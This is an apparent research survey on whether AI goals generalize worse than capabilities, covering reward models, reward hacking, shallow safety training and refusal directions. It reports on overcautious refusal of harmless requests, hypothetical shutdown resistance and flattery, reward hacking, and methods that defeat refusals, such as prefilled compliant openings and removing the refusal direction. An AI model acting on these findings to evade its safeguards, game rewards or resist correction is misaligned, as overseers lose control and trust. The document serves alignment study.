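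The other mechanism is that capable agents correct their own mistakes but not their own goals. Suppose a model has learned a sound method for calculating logarithms, but has also learned from quirks in its training data that the answer nearly always begins with a 2. Asked for the base-10 logarithm of 5,000, it may give 2.699 instead of about 3.699. The error soon shows, because 10 to the power of 2.699 is only about 500, and a simulation of a suspension bridge that uses the figure may give absurd results in a storm. A capable model can trace the fault and recalculate without its trainers' help, this time ignoring the learned bias toward 2.

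Suppose the same model has learned to be nice but also, because its raters enjoyed flattery, to make people psychologically dependent on it. It might detect this tendency, but no failed simulation would show it to be a mistake. Whether the model tried to remove the tendency would depend on what it already valued, and it might instead decide that it disliked being nice. Bushnaq sees the same contrast in people. Students whose adrenaline surges in a mathematics test try to calm down because the surge gets in the way of something they want. They feel no such urge to correct their interest in sex, even though contraception has separated it from reproduction.

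This is the strongest argument that the gap carries over to language models. It applies to any system that pursues an aim, checks its results and reasons about what went wrong, even one without separate parts. The argument is about generalization rather than persistence, so it allows the bad hunch about logarithms to stay in the weights indefinitely, as long as the model overrides it each time.

The argument depends on tasks whose results the model can check. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) reports that AIs seem to barely try at tasks that are very hard to check, such as conceptual work and writing. If they lack the skill, then feedback from the world doesn't teach every skill. If they have the skill but don't apply it, the failure is closer to one of disposition, which would fit Bushnaq's position better. Byrnes had similarly heard that training early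 reasoning models on problems with known answers improved their work on new scientific and mathematical problems but made their poetry slightly worse.

A chatbot may also have an external standard for its values, because some developers write down how their models should behave. A model that wanted to match this description could treat its own flattery as an error. Bushnaq accepts that a model might want to value what its trainers want it to value, but replies that the trainers would first have to instill this desire, and cleanly enough for it to dominate the model's other desires. How cleanly post-training does this is an empirical question.

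### What human evolution can show

Yudkowsky, Soares and Bushnaq all cite human evolution. Natural selection favored whatever spread an individual's genes, yet people came to want food, sex and company for their own sake. Once they understood enough, they invented condoms, which let them have sex without passing on their genes. Their capabilities carried over to the modern world, but their "alignment" with the goal of spreading genes didn't.

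Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replies that the leap in human capabilities had a cause that AI development lacks. In most species, what an animal learns dies with it, and only small genetic changes pass to the next generation. Pope supposes that a brain updates itself twice a second for a generation of 20 years:

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion updates.

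Humans take about a billion learning steps in a lifetime for each step evolution takes. When they began to pass on knowledge through culture, keeping even one part in 10,000 of this learning was enough to make culture roughly 100,000 times faster than evolution. AI developers have no comparable speedup available, because they don't train a system for a billion steps, delete it, and then slightly adjust the design of the next one.

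Pope's point about goals is more relevant to the gap. He argues that ancient and modern people are the results of two separate training runs, because a modern brain learns from birth in a world with supermarkets and contraception. The evolutionary story instead treats humans as one system, trained in the ancestral environment and then deployed in the modern one. Goal misgeneralization requires a single trained system that meets new inputs, as the coin agent did. Pope is right about this, so evolution is a poor example of the gap, whether the AI has one part or several. His objection doesn't affect the arguments from feedback and self-repair, which don't need the example.

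Pope also says that if the mechanism behind the human leap doesn't apply to AI, nobody should cite evolution in forecasts of AI progress, even as an illustration. Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, calls this quite a leap. Applying this rule consistently would exclude most arguments from past cases, because a past case whose mechanism we understand seldom matches the new case exactly.

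Pope also makes a positive case that alignment will generalize. He lists eight alignment techniques, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, and eleven recent advances in capability, such as a better way to balance a model's size against the amount of its training data. He doesn't expect catastrophic interference in any of the 88 pairings of a technique with an advance, though engineers may have to adjust some settings. He makes an exception for techniques that rely on the details of a network's internal structure.

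This claim is about methods that developers can reapply to each new model, not about the objective a model has learned. The training method used on the coin agents would presumably also work on a larger network, but the larger agent could still run past the coin. Pope is more worried about AIs that repeatedly refine their own training data, because he thinks current models get their values mainly from data, and repeated refinement could move those values away from human ones. He considers this risk manageable. His worry is about whether objectives persist as training continues.

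Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor analogy and tries to build a better one. He imagines a demigod, Ev, who designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have as many surviving descendants as possible. Ev gives them brains that learn and innate drives, such as a taste for sugar and an aversion to pain. The drives correspond to a reward function, and growing up corresponds to training. Ev tests her humans in Africa, finds that they behave as she hoped, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, they are eating ice cream, exploring imaginary landscapes in video games and taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them.

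Other writers reply that Ev should be fairly pleased, since people still have children and haven't died out. Byrnes answers that Ev could have chosen the same design with several different intentions, so nobody can say whether she succeeded, only that she would be surprised. The maze agent that chose the yellow gem over the red line raises the same problem, because it was unclear what its designers had wanted. The learners in the story of Ev also never stop learning, whereas a chatbot's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. The story is therefore a better warning about systems that keep training themselves than about a chatbot facing an unusual question.

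### The case that alignment generalizes further

Byrnes takes Beren Millidge's 2024 essay *Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities* as a leading statement of the opposing view. Millidge starts from a passing remark by chatbot researchers that reward models usually generalize better than the models they are used to train. He treats alignment as roughly the ability to judge outcomes, and gives five reasons to think this ability generalizes more easily than capabilities do.

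His first reason is that a reward model needs very little machinery of its own. It can consist of a language model with a single extra layer, which takes n numbers describing the network's internal activity, h₁ to hₙ, and computes

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b.

If n is 4,096, the layer has 4,097 adjustable numbers, while the network beneath it may have billions. A layer this small can tell good answers from bad ones only if the network has already computed most of what distinguishes them. Millidge adds that language models judge ethical questions about as well as people do. He expected this because people constantly write about their values.

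This is good evidence that pretraining supplies knowledge of human values with almost no extra effort, however accurate reward models turn out to be on unfamiliar material. But it is evidence about alignment only if the agent has a separate reward model that guides its actions. PlaNet pursues whatever its reward model scores highly, so improving the reward model improves the objective. A chatbot doesn't normally consult a reward model after training, so it may have the knowledge needed to judge its own answer and still give a bad one. On this point, the optimist's argument depends more on having a separate reward model than the pessimists' arguments do.

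Millidge also draws on the theory of computation, where checking a proof is generally much easier than finding one, to argue that recognizing a good state of the world is easier than bringing it about. But a proof checker has a fixed standard and all the information it needs. Judging a plan is harder than judging its result because it also requires foresight, and Yudkowsky argues that people can't foresee the results of plans that depend on facts only the AI has worked out. Even if a language model could judge perfectly, its judgments would still have to control what it does.

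Another of the five reasons is that an AI that is unsure whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad and usually do fine, whereas uncertainty about how the world works calls for carefully judged exploration. This kind of caution could work in a single network, provided that the network is uncertain about the outcomes it misjudges. The coin agent's critic assigned a high value to the end of the level whether or not there was a coin there, so its estimates would not have prompted caution. Caution can also make a chatbot less useful, since one that treats every unclear request as harmful will turn down many harmless ones.

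The remaining two reasons come from human life. Millidge says that most human problems arise because people don't know what they want or can't get it, and very few because they mistake bad situations for good ones. The second reason is that young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they are good at getting it. This shows that wants can be robust, as did the maze agents' consistent choices between unfamiliar objects, but it doesn't show that they will be the wants somebody else intended. A toddler who wants the whole cake has an objective that generalizes to every new cake, but it may not be the objective his parents hoped for.

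Much of what Millidge and the pessimists say can be true at once, because his evidence from reward models and ethical questions is about knowing what people value, while their examples are about acting on something else. Soares's AI that resists shutdown and Bushnaq's flatterer could both perfectly understand what their trainers wanted. Millidge acknowledges the missing step from knowing values to acting on them. He writes that he doesn't completely understand how values get into the part of an agent that acts without planning, and he expects that a policy optimizing hard against its reward model may find flaws in that model.

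### Better knowledge and a wrong goal

Ngo and colleagues argue that a highly capable model would not necessarily adopt its developers' intentions as its goal, even if it understood them. The training algorithm selects goals, favoring those that score well in training and those that are simple for the network to represent. Simple goals are not necessarily good ones, although simplicity can sometimes help, since "follow instructions" is a simpler goal than "follow instructions in English".

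The remark that a better dynamics model can worsen the pursuit of a wrong goal describes a consequence of the gap, but doesn't show that knowledge generalizes further than objectives. It applies to planners with separate parts, though something similar can happen in a single network. Ngo and colleagues cite work on prompts that contain consistently false labels. Smaller language models commonly ignored the labels, while larger ones picked up the pattern and produced more falsehoods. The larger models may have been following the examples rather than pursuing a wrong goal, but their greater ability still made their answers less true.

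They give a further reason why growing capability could strain even a nearly correct objective. Imagine an AI that wants to be honest and also wants to make as much money as possible. Its idea of honesty is slightly off, so it classifies a few dishonest schemes as honest. If it misclassifies each scheme independently with probability p, and it can think of n profitable but dishonest schemes, the chance that at least one gets through is

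1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose, for illustration, that p, the chance that a dishonest scheme passes as honest by the AI's own standard, is 1 percent. An AI that can generate 10 such schemes has about a 10 percent chance of finding one that passes. An AI that can generate 500 has a chance above 99 percent, even though its concept of honesty is just as good. The danger may be greater than these numbers suggest, because a system that searches for profitable schemes will concentrate its search where its own rules are loose.

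The calculation doesn't require separate parts, but a shared network might change p. If the learning that produces more schemes also produces a better concept of honesty, p could fall as the number of schemes, n, rises. To keep the risk at 10 percent with 500 schemes, p would have to fall from 1 percent to about 0.02 percent. The theory doesn't establish whether it would fall that fast. This is one of the few places where the design of a language model could decide the matter, depending on whether the concept that improves is also the one that governs behavior.

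### How much the AI does on its own

Byrnes tries to reconcile the two sides by asking how much autonomy each assumes. He says people make scientific progress by generating ideas, selecting the ones that hold up, and building further ideas on those. An AI that did all this by itself would keep creating its own distribution shift, because each discovery would give it options that nobody had considered during its training. Its capabilities would survive, since testing ideas against evidence and consistency works in any orderly world, but it would have no comparable test for its objective as it faced one unfamiliar choice after another.

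Byrnes describes the optimists as picturing an AI that works under supervision. People can have firm preferences about things they don't know how to do. Byrnes doesn't know how to make a super-plague, but he is against making one. An AI that learned such preferences could apply them well beyond its abilities, and could ask when it was unsure. If people took part in each step, they could also give their opinion of each new option as it came up.

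This explains much of the disagreement, and it applies to a single network as well as to a modular agent. Supervision reduces how far an objective has to generalize, because people keep supplying fresh guidance before the situation has changed much, but it doesn't make the objective generalize any further. A closely supervised chatbot could therefore behave well for years with an objective that would fail if the chatbot worked alone.

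Byrnes leans toward pessimism. He doubts that people will stay involved in every step, and he isn't sure that an AI would remain obedient as it kept reflecting. He also considers a plan in which developers set a learned concept, such as human flourishing, as the AI's explicit goal. This would use the advantage that a shared network's concepts might offer, but he knows of no precedent for such a goal lasting as new ideas keep arising.

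In early 2025 Byrnes wrote that publicly available models didn't yet combine the three ingredients to any significant degree, because they could accumulate ideas only within a single context or through further training by their developers. AI agents have become much more autonomous since then, so the supervised case now describes current use less well. He argues that the behavior of models from before this transition can't settle what happens after it. That is reasonable, but a gap in existing language models would show up under much smaller shifts, which experiments can test.

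## Tests of language models trained as separate reward models

A language model's objective is easiest to test when the model is a reward model, which scores answers so that developers can use the scores to train a chatbot. A reward model is the nearest counterpart to the reward predictor in an agent like PlaNet, because both learn an objective from data and can be tested separately. Researchers can give a reward model unfamiliar answers and check whether it still scores the better ones higher, whereas they had to infer the coin agents' objective from where the agents ran.

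### How a reward model learns to score

Each training example has a prompt, two answers, and a label from a person or another model that marks the better answer. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) turn the scores of two answers, A and B, into a predicted label with the formula that Brown and Young used for their maze agents: the probability that A is better is 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

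Training adjusts the network to reduce the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the chosen answer. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability for A is 73 percent. The loss is 0.31 if A was chosen and 1.31 if B was. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same probability and losses, so only the difference between two scores is meaningful.

A reward model's score usually comes from the kind of small added layer that Millidge's argument relied on. But several objectives can fit the same preference labels. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) note in *reWordBench* that preference datasets are usually small and that the preferred answer in them is often the longer one. "Prefer the longer answer" may then fit the data nearly as well as "prefer the better answer".

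### The GENIES study

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, trained reward models on one kind of instruction and tested them on another. They built 69 such distribution shifts in 8 categories. Their main model, LLaMA-30B, is far weaker than current ones, but the study included a control that most later work lacks. For each shift, they also trained the model on up to 650 examples of the new kind to see how well it could do. Its accuracy was close to 100 percent on most shifts, so the original reward model's failures were seldom due to a lack of ability.

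Many of the reward models generalized well. One trained on Python programming picked the better answer to questions about American history 84 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. That was 87 percent of what it achieved when trained on history. Another, trained on easy puzzles that involve completing a pattern of shapes, reached 75 percent on much harder ones.

Clymer and colleagues then built distribution shifts to expose particular failures. One prompt asked for the name of an animal that barks and told the responder not to write in capitals, even though using capitals would earn $100. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often preferred the answer in capitals. They also favored accurate answers when the instruction asked for inaccurate ones, and answers that repeated common human misconceptions. Clymer and colleagues conclude that the models had learned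 to favor personas like those in internet text, not to judge whether an answer followed the instruction.

Many of these mistakes could be predicted by a simple rule of picking whichever answer the language model finds more probable as text. The trained reward model agreed with this rule on 70 percent of the test examples but picked the right answer on only 66 percent. This is surprising because the scoring layer starts out random, with no built-in preference for probable text. Clymer and colleagues suspect that training favors features that are common in pretraining data, though they consider their evidence weak. If they are right, the reward model gets part of its objective from pretraining, as well as its knowledge.

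GENIES comes close to a real test of the gap. These reward models were capable of judging instruction-following, by Shah and colleagues' definition, but judged something else. However, the extra training may have taught the models new skills, making them look more capable than they had been. The failures also came from datasets designed to produce them, so they don't show how often reward models fail in ordinary use. Larger models did better on the ordinary shifts but, on average, not on those designed to expose failures. The largest model studied had 30 billion parameters, so that pattern may not hold for today's models.

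### Newer benchmarks

RewardBench 2 tests whether a reward model can pick the one right answer out of four, mostly on prompts that no earlier benchmark had used. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench, partly because guessing now yields 25 percent instead of 50. The best model in the paper's table got 96.7 percent on safety, which measures whether it correctly prefers compliance or refusal, but 77.6 on mathematics and 66.3 on precise instructions such as avoiding a certain letter. The tasks differ in difficulty, so these scores don't show which kind of judgment generalizes better.

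Wu and colleagues tested more directly whether reward models rely on surface features. They altered the original RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change how the answers rank. In its mathematics questions, the result was always in a box in the right answer and under a heading in the wrong one. When they swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy fell from over 95 percent to 73 percent. Some other alterations lowered models' accuracy to below chance.

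They also trained their own reward models, and the results allow a rough comparison between judgments of harm and judgments of correctness. The table gives accuracy on the original questions and how many points it fell when another model paraphrased the questions.

| Reward model | Safety, original | Safety, points lost | Reasoning, original | Reasoning, points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 84.6% | 11.8 | 86.6% | 4.9 |
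| Trained to score paraphrases alike | 78.9% | 3.9 | 84.9% | 5.5 |

With standard training, the safety judgments were more fragile under the same kind of change, as expected if the gap carries over. Training the model to give paraphrases similar scores reversed the order and somewhat reduced accuracy on the original questions. The fragility of the safety judgments was therefore not a fixed property of objectives. The coin agents similarly improved when a few of their training levels had the coin in a different place.

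Other benchmarks test whether reward models can adapt to what a particular user wants. For *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) wrote prompts that each call for one of four answers in different styles. For example, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery calls for the short formal answer, and a safety workshop for teenagers calls for the chatty one. Among 24 reward models, the highest accuracy was 70 percent when choosing between two answers and 49 percent when choosing among all four. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored below 76 percent in every domain. Neither result is good evidence for the gap, because a model that misreads what a user wants may lack knowledge, and neither benchmark has a control like the one in GENIES to rule that out.

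### Reward models under heavy optimization

Using a reward model creates its own distribution shift. As a chatbot trains for higher scores, it produces answers that were rare in the preference data, which the reward model must then score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward hacking as a shift of this kind. In reward hacking, a model earns high scores without doing what the designers intended. MuZero's reward predictions likewise got worse for actions it seldom chose.

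Measuring the damage requires knowing the true quality of every answer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a "gold" reward model for this in place of human judges. The gold model labelled the training pairs, and a second reward model (the proxy) was trained on those labels. The researchers then optimized answers against the proxy, for example with best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With more optimization, the gold score at first rose along with the proxy score, then levelled off or fell.

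Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the achievable improvement depends on the amount of preference data. In their theory it grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K)),

where M is the number of labelled comparisons and K measures how far the optimized model's answers may drift from the original model's. Once K exceeds log M, further drift brings no benefit and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons fit the predicted dependence on M well. The return on data is poor: with 500 times as many comparisons, √(log M) rises by only about 40 percent. The theory treats the quality of each answer as independent of all the others, so a comparison reveals nothing about answers outside it. Real reward models do generalize between answers, which makes the good fit somewhat surprising.

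The problem also affects scores based on written checklists. In a medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score on questions unlike those in training peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising to 72 percent.

This resembles the problem Ngo and colleagues warn about, planning with a wrong reward model, but here the reward model is what fails to generalize. The chatbot learned to produce what earned reward, so it didn't misgeneralize as the coin agent did. These experiments also don't measure whether any model's knowledge stayed accurate on the same answers. They mainly show that good average accuracy is too weak a standard. Clymer and colleagues point out that a reward model used for training has to be reliable even in the worst case, because the model it trains may learn to exploit its weaknesses.

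### Two ways of reading a score from one network

If an objective's separateness determines how well it generalizes, changing only that separateness should make a difference. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran something close to this experiment in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They trained pairs of reward models from the same starting network, with the same data and loss, and varied only where the score came from.

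An explicit reward model has the usual added layer, called a linear head, which takes the network's internal representation of the prompt and answer as its input. An implicit reward model has no such layer. Its score is

β × ln(P(answer) / P₀(answer)),

where P is the probability the model now gives to that exact answer, P₀ is the probability it gave before this training, and β is a fixed positive number. If training doubles an answer's probability, the answer's score is 0.69β. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train chatbots, uses this score and so needs no separate reward model.

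Earlier work had found that implicit reward models usually rank answers less accurately than explicit ones. One suggested reason was that implicit models must learn to produce good answers as well as recognize them. Razin and colleagues tested this with a puzzle in which the solution is a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. On new puzzles, the implicit model distinguished correct from incorrect routes 99.3 percent of the time, against 98.0 for the explicit model, yet it never generated a correct route itself. The suggested reason therefore fails, because the implicit model learned to recognize correct routes without learning to produce them.

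Their own explanation is that implicit models depend more on exact wording. To make the mathematics manageable, they assume that training leaves the internal representations fixed. One small training step then changes an explicit model's score for a new answer in proportion to

h(new) · (h(chosen) − h(rejected)),

where h is the list of numbers representing an answer, and the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The new answer's score rises if its representation is more like the chosen answer's than the rejected one's. Since representations tend to reflect meaning, the new answer need not share any words with the chosen one.

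For an implicit model, the corresponding formula also compares individual tokens. A similar representation raises the new answer's score where the tokens match, but can lower it where they differ. In the simplest case, answers are one word long, and training teaches a model to score "yes" above "no". The model's output layer has a separate set of weights for each word, and this training changes only the weights for "yes" and "no", so the model never learns to score "certainly" above "nope". Razin and colleagues prove that its accuracy on unseen words stays at 50 percent. An explicit model uses the same weights for every answer and can rank the new words correctly if its representations separate agreement from disagreement.

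They then tested the prediction by training all the weights. Four language models learned to prefer a few sentences expressing agreement to a few expressing disagreement. The explicit and implicit versions both ranked these sentences perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models still scored 100 percent, but the implicit ones scored about 2 percent. Guessing would score 50 percent, so the implicit models almost always preferred the paraphrases expressing disagreement.

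More realistic tests used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy for choosing between two answers.

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Similar mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
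| Mathematics | Mathematics worded differently | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The mathematics results strongly support the theory, since new wording reduced the implicit models to guessing and didn't hurt the explicit ones. The chat results are less clear. The explicit models were already ahead on familiar chat, and rewording narrowed their lead. They kept about 65 percent of their margin over chance, while the implicit models kept about 70 percent. When the subject changed from chat to mathematics and code, the implicit models outperformed the explicit ones by 10 points. Razin and colleagues leave the explanation to future work.

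### What the comparison says about separateness

A separate head therefore helps under some shifts and hurts under others. Even where it helps, the separateness is probably not the reason. Razin and colleagues also tested a reward model with no added head. They asked the language model whether an answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. This model handled paraphrases as well as the explicit models did. Like them, it scores a representation of the whole answer, whereas an implicit model scores the probability of particular words. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) also found that the form of the output matters for value functions. A critic that generates its assessment as text did modestly better than a conventional critic on familiar problems, and had less than half the conventional critic's error on a harder mathematics test.

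The experiment doesn't settle whether the dynamics-objective gap carries over, because it compares two ways of expressing an objective, not an objective with knowledge. The explicit reward model doesn't keep objective and knowledge apart either, since its reward head is tiny and preference training in the experiments also changed the network beneath it.

A larger limitation is that a reward model is a training tool, not the trained chatbot's goal. The implicit score looks closer to a goal because it comes from the chatbot's probabilities. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) shows that a chatbot trained by DPO is the best possible policy for its own implicit reward, given a penalty for drifting from the starting model. But this follows from how the score is defined and doesn't show that the chatbot aims at anything. An implicit model that ranks two unfamiliar paraphrases backward might still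 agree almost every time in practice, using the sentences it learned.

A good separate reward model doesn't guarantee a good chatbot, either. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models of the time, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse results after training. Malik and colleagues found that results can be much worse when the reward model and the chatbot come from different model families, however well the reward model scores on its own. Over-optimization can also happen without a separate reward model. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), chatbots trained by DPO and similar methods get worse when training moves them too far from where they started.

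## Comparisons of models before and after safety training

Researchers compare a chatbot with its base model to find out what training changed, since a reward model shows only what developers asked for. They have mostly studied safety training, the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. If refusal turned out to be a small addition that left most of the model's knowledge unchanged, a language model would look more like an agent with a separate objective.

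### Where in an answer the models differ

At each step of an answer, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared these probabilities in chat models and their base models. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give identical probabilities and grows as they disagree. For the k-th token of an answer y to a request x, it is

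Σ P_chat(v | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) × ln( P_chat(v | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) / P_base(v | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) ),

where the sum runs over every possible next token v. Both models have read the same request and the same first k − 1 tokens of the answer.

To see how the measure behaves, take some invented figures and sort the possible tokens into two groups. At the first token of an answer to a harmful request, the chat model begins a refusal 98 percent of the time and the base model 5 percent. The divergence is

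0.98 × ln(0.98 / 0.05) + 0.02 × ln(0.02 / 0.95) ≈ 2.8 nats,

a nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Later in the same answer, the chat model gives the likeliest group of continuations 60 percent and the base model gives it 58 percent. The divergence there is under 0.001 nats, more than 3,000 times smaller.

Qi and colleagues paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers and measured how much the predictions of 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and Gemma models before and after safety training diverged along those answers. The divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later on. Safety training had mainly changed how answers begin, and the new beginnings were formulaic, with the Llama chat model opening with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1 percent of cases.

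A few opening words can make a model look safe, because the base model learned in pretraining that text that starts as a refusal usually continues as one. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the requests. When the researchers supplied the opening words of a refusal, that rate fell to between 2.1 and 16.4 percent, depending on the wording.

Conversely, when an answer had already begun to comply, the chat models' rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50 percent. The weights had not changed, so this is a failure of generalization, and it closely resembles the coin experiment. "Refuse harmful requests" and "open the answer to a harmful request with a refusal" produce the same behavior in training, because a model that always opens with a refusal never reaches the middle of a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues add that people who write training examples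 have no reason to write a refusal that interrupts a harmful answer.

This evidence has the same weakness as the coin experiment. The chat models still wrote fluently and to the point in the new situation, but the change targeted the one thing their refusals depended on and did not test their knowledge as hard.

Qi and colleagues trained the Llama chat model on 256 harmful requests, with answers that could comply for up to 100 tokens before switching to a refusal. They mixed in ordinary tasks to keep the model useful. When an answer had already begun to comply, the model went on to produce harmful content 3 to 5 percent of the time, down from 42 to 57 percent. It also resisted two other kinds of attack better, although one of them still succeeded almost a fifth of the time. Its general helpfulness score fell from 51.8 to 49.5 percent. As with the coin, a few examples that distinguished the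 intended rule (refuse at any point in an answer) from the learned one (refuse only at the start) made a large difference, so the shallowness of the original safety training came at least partly from its data.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

These findings fit a broader claim, the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023. It holds that a language model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment training teaches it which format to use when it talks to people.

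*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* argues that terms like "knowledge" and "capabilities" make the superficial alignment hypothesis too vague, and that critics have exploited this. Some showed that performance on many tasks keeps improving through a great deal of post-training. In the paper's more exact version, a task is complex if no short program performs it well, and the hypothesis is that many complex tasks need only a short program if the program can use a pretrained model. In tests on SmolLM3 and Olmo 3, post-trained models needed far shorter programs than pretrained ones to reach the same strong performance, so post-training had made existing abilities easier to use.

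*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tried to isolate the superficial part of what alignment training had taught a model and add only that to the base model. This was enough for safety and for avoiding toxic text, but the modified base model still did worse than the fully aligned one on mathematics problems and on questions that invite common falsehoods. The hypothesis that alignment is superficial seems to describe refusals better than post-training as a whole.

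The base model's ability to finish other people's refusals suggests that it had already learned what refusals are like and how someone who refuses goes on. On this reading, a small change in the opening tokens triggered a pattern that came mostly from pretraining. The change could also be taken as support for the gap, with safety training altering the model's dispositions only superficially and leaving its deeper knowledge in place. But the size of the change is a poor guide to how much of the behavior is new, and an even worse guide to how widely the behavior will generalize.

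### Refusal as a direction

The same question arises inside the network. As a language model processes a token, it keeps a list of several thousand numbers, which each layer reads and adds to. Researchers treat this list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction in this space is a way of changing the numbers together in fixed proportions.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters on harmful and harmless requests, and computed

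r = average activity on harmful requests − average activity on harmless requests.

If the list had only two numbers, averaging (5, 1) on harmful requests and (1, 1) on harmless ones, r would be the difference, (4, 0). Only the first number would distinguish the two groups. In practice, the researchers computed an r for each layer and position and kept the one with the strongest effect on refusals.

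Adding this direction to a model's activity made it refuse harmless requests. One Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction made the models answer many of the harmful requests they would otherwise have refused, while their other abilities hardly changed. Llama-3 70B's score went from 79.9 to 79.8 percent on a broad knowledge exam and from 91.2 to 90.8 percent on mathematics problems. The exception was a test of common falsehoods, where scores consistently dropped by a few points. That test includes questions about stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to topics that models refuse to discuss.

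This is the best evidence that refusal works like a detachable part, but it is not evidence that refusal generalizes poorly. PlaNet's reward model, for example, is completely separate from its dynamics model and could still generalize perfectly.

The claim that refusal is a single direction also needs some qualification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety and refusals because a request was unclear or beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed, and the safety-related ones were more similar to one another than to the rest. Yet steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. The paper attributes these results to a core that all the refusals share, plus features that shape the style of each kind.

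### Recognizing harm and refusing it

Arditi and colleagues were cautious about interpreting their direction because they had found it by contrasting harmful with harmless requests. Chat models refuse the harmful requests, so the direction could have represented harm or danger just as well as refusal.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated harmfulness from refusal by studying cases where the model mistakenly answered harmful requests or refused harmless ones. A prompt to a chat model consists of the user's request followed by a few formatting tokens. At the last token of the request, the model's activity tended to group requests by whether they were harmful, whether or not the model went on to refuse them. At the last formatting token, it grouped them by whether the model would refuse.

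Zhao and colleagues then asked the model after each request whether the request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, pushing the model's activity along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", which they take to mean that the model's judgment had not changed. This second result is weaker evidence than it looks because, as they explain in an online discussion of their work, the refusal direction may elicit whichever words of refusal fit the context. The model would then have said "No" whatever its judgment of the request. The experiment still shows that the two directions have different effects.

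Some attacks that get past a model's refusals leave its harm signal largely intact. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from this signal in one model, Qwen2. It caught 75 percent of harmful requests that relied on persuasion, compared with 17.8 percent for a dedicated safety classifier. Attacks of this kind resemble the 27 requests that the invented chatbot represented as harmful but still answered.

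A model can also fall short in detecting harmful requests. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied a multilingual model whose internal signal that a request is harmful was clearest in the middle layers, where little trace of the request's language remained. The internal change that accompanied a refusal was largest in late layers and almost unrelated to this harm signal. But the harm signal was considerably stronger in English than in any of the Indian languages tested. If such a model refuses less reliably in those languages, part of the reason may be that it detects harm less clearly, which is a failure of knowledge.

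*HARC* (2026) reports that the directions for harm recognition and refusal diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and proposes training that couples them. If harm recognition generalizes well, coupling refusal to it should help refusal generalize too.

### What post-training keeps and what it builds

None of this shows which parts existed before post-training. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) directly compared several base models with their post-trained versions.

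Researchers located knowledge in the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B using pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They ran the model on the false statement, replaced its activity at one layer and one token with the activity from the true statement, and checked whether its verdict moved from false toward true. They repeated this for every layer and token to map where the knowledge mattered. The two versions' maps correlated at 0.98 or higher on every set of statements. Activity copied from the base model into the chat model also shifted the verdict almost every time. Copying in the other direction often failed, so post-training had added new ways of representing facts while leaving the old ones usable.

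The direction that distinguishes true statements from false ones was also very similar before and after. When applied to the chat model, a classifier built on the base model's activity sorted statements about as accurately as one built on the chat model's activity. The differences in accuracy ranged from −2.3 to +3.8 points.

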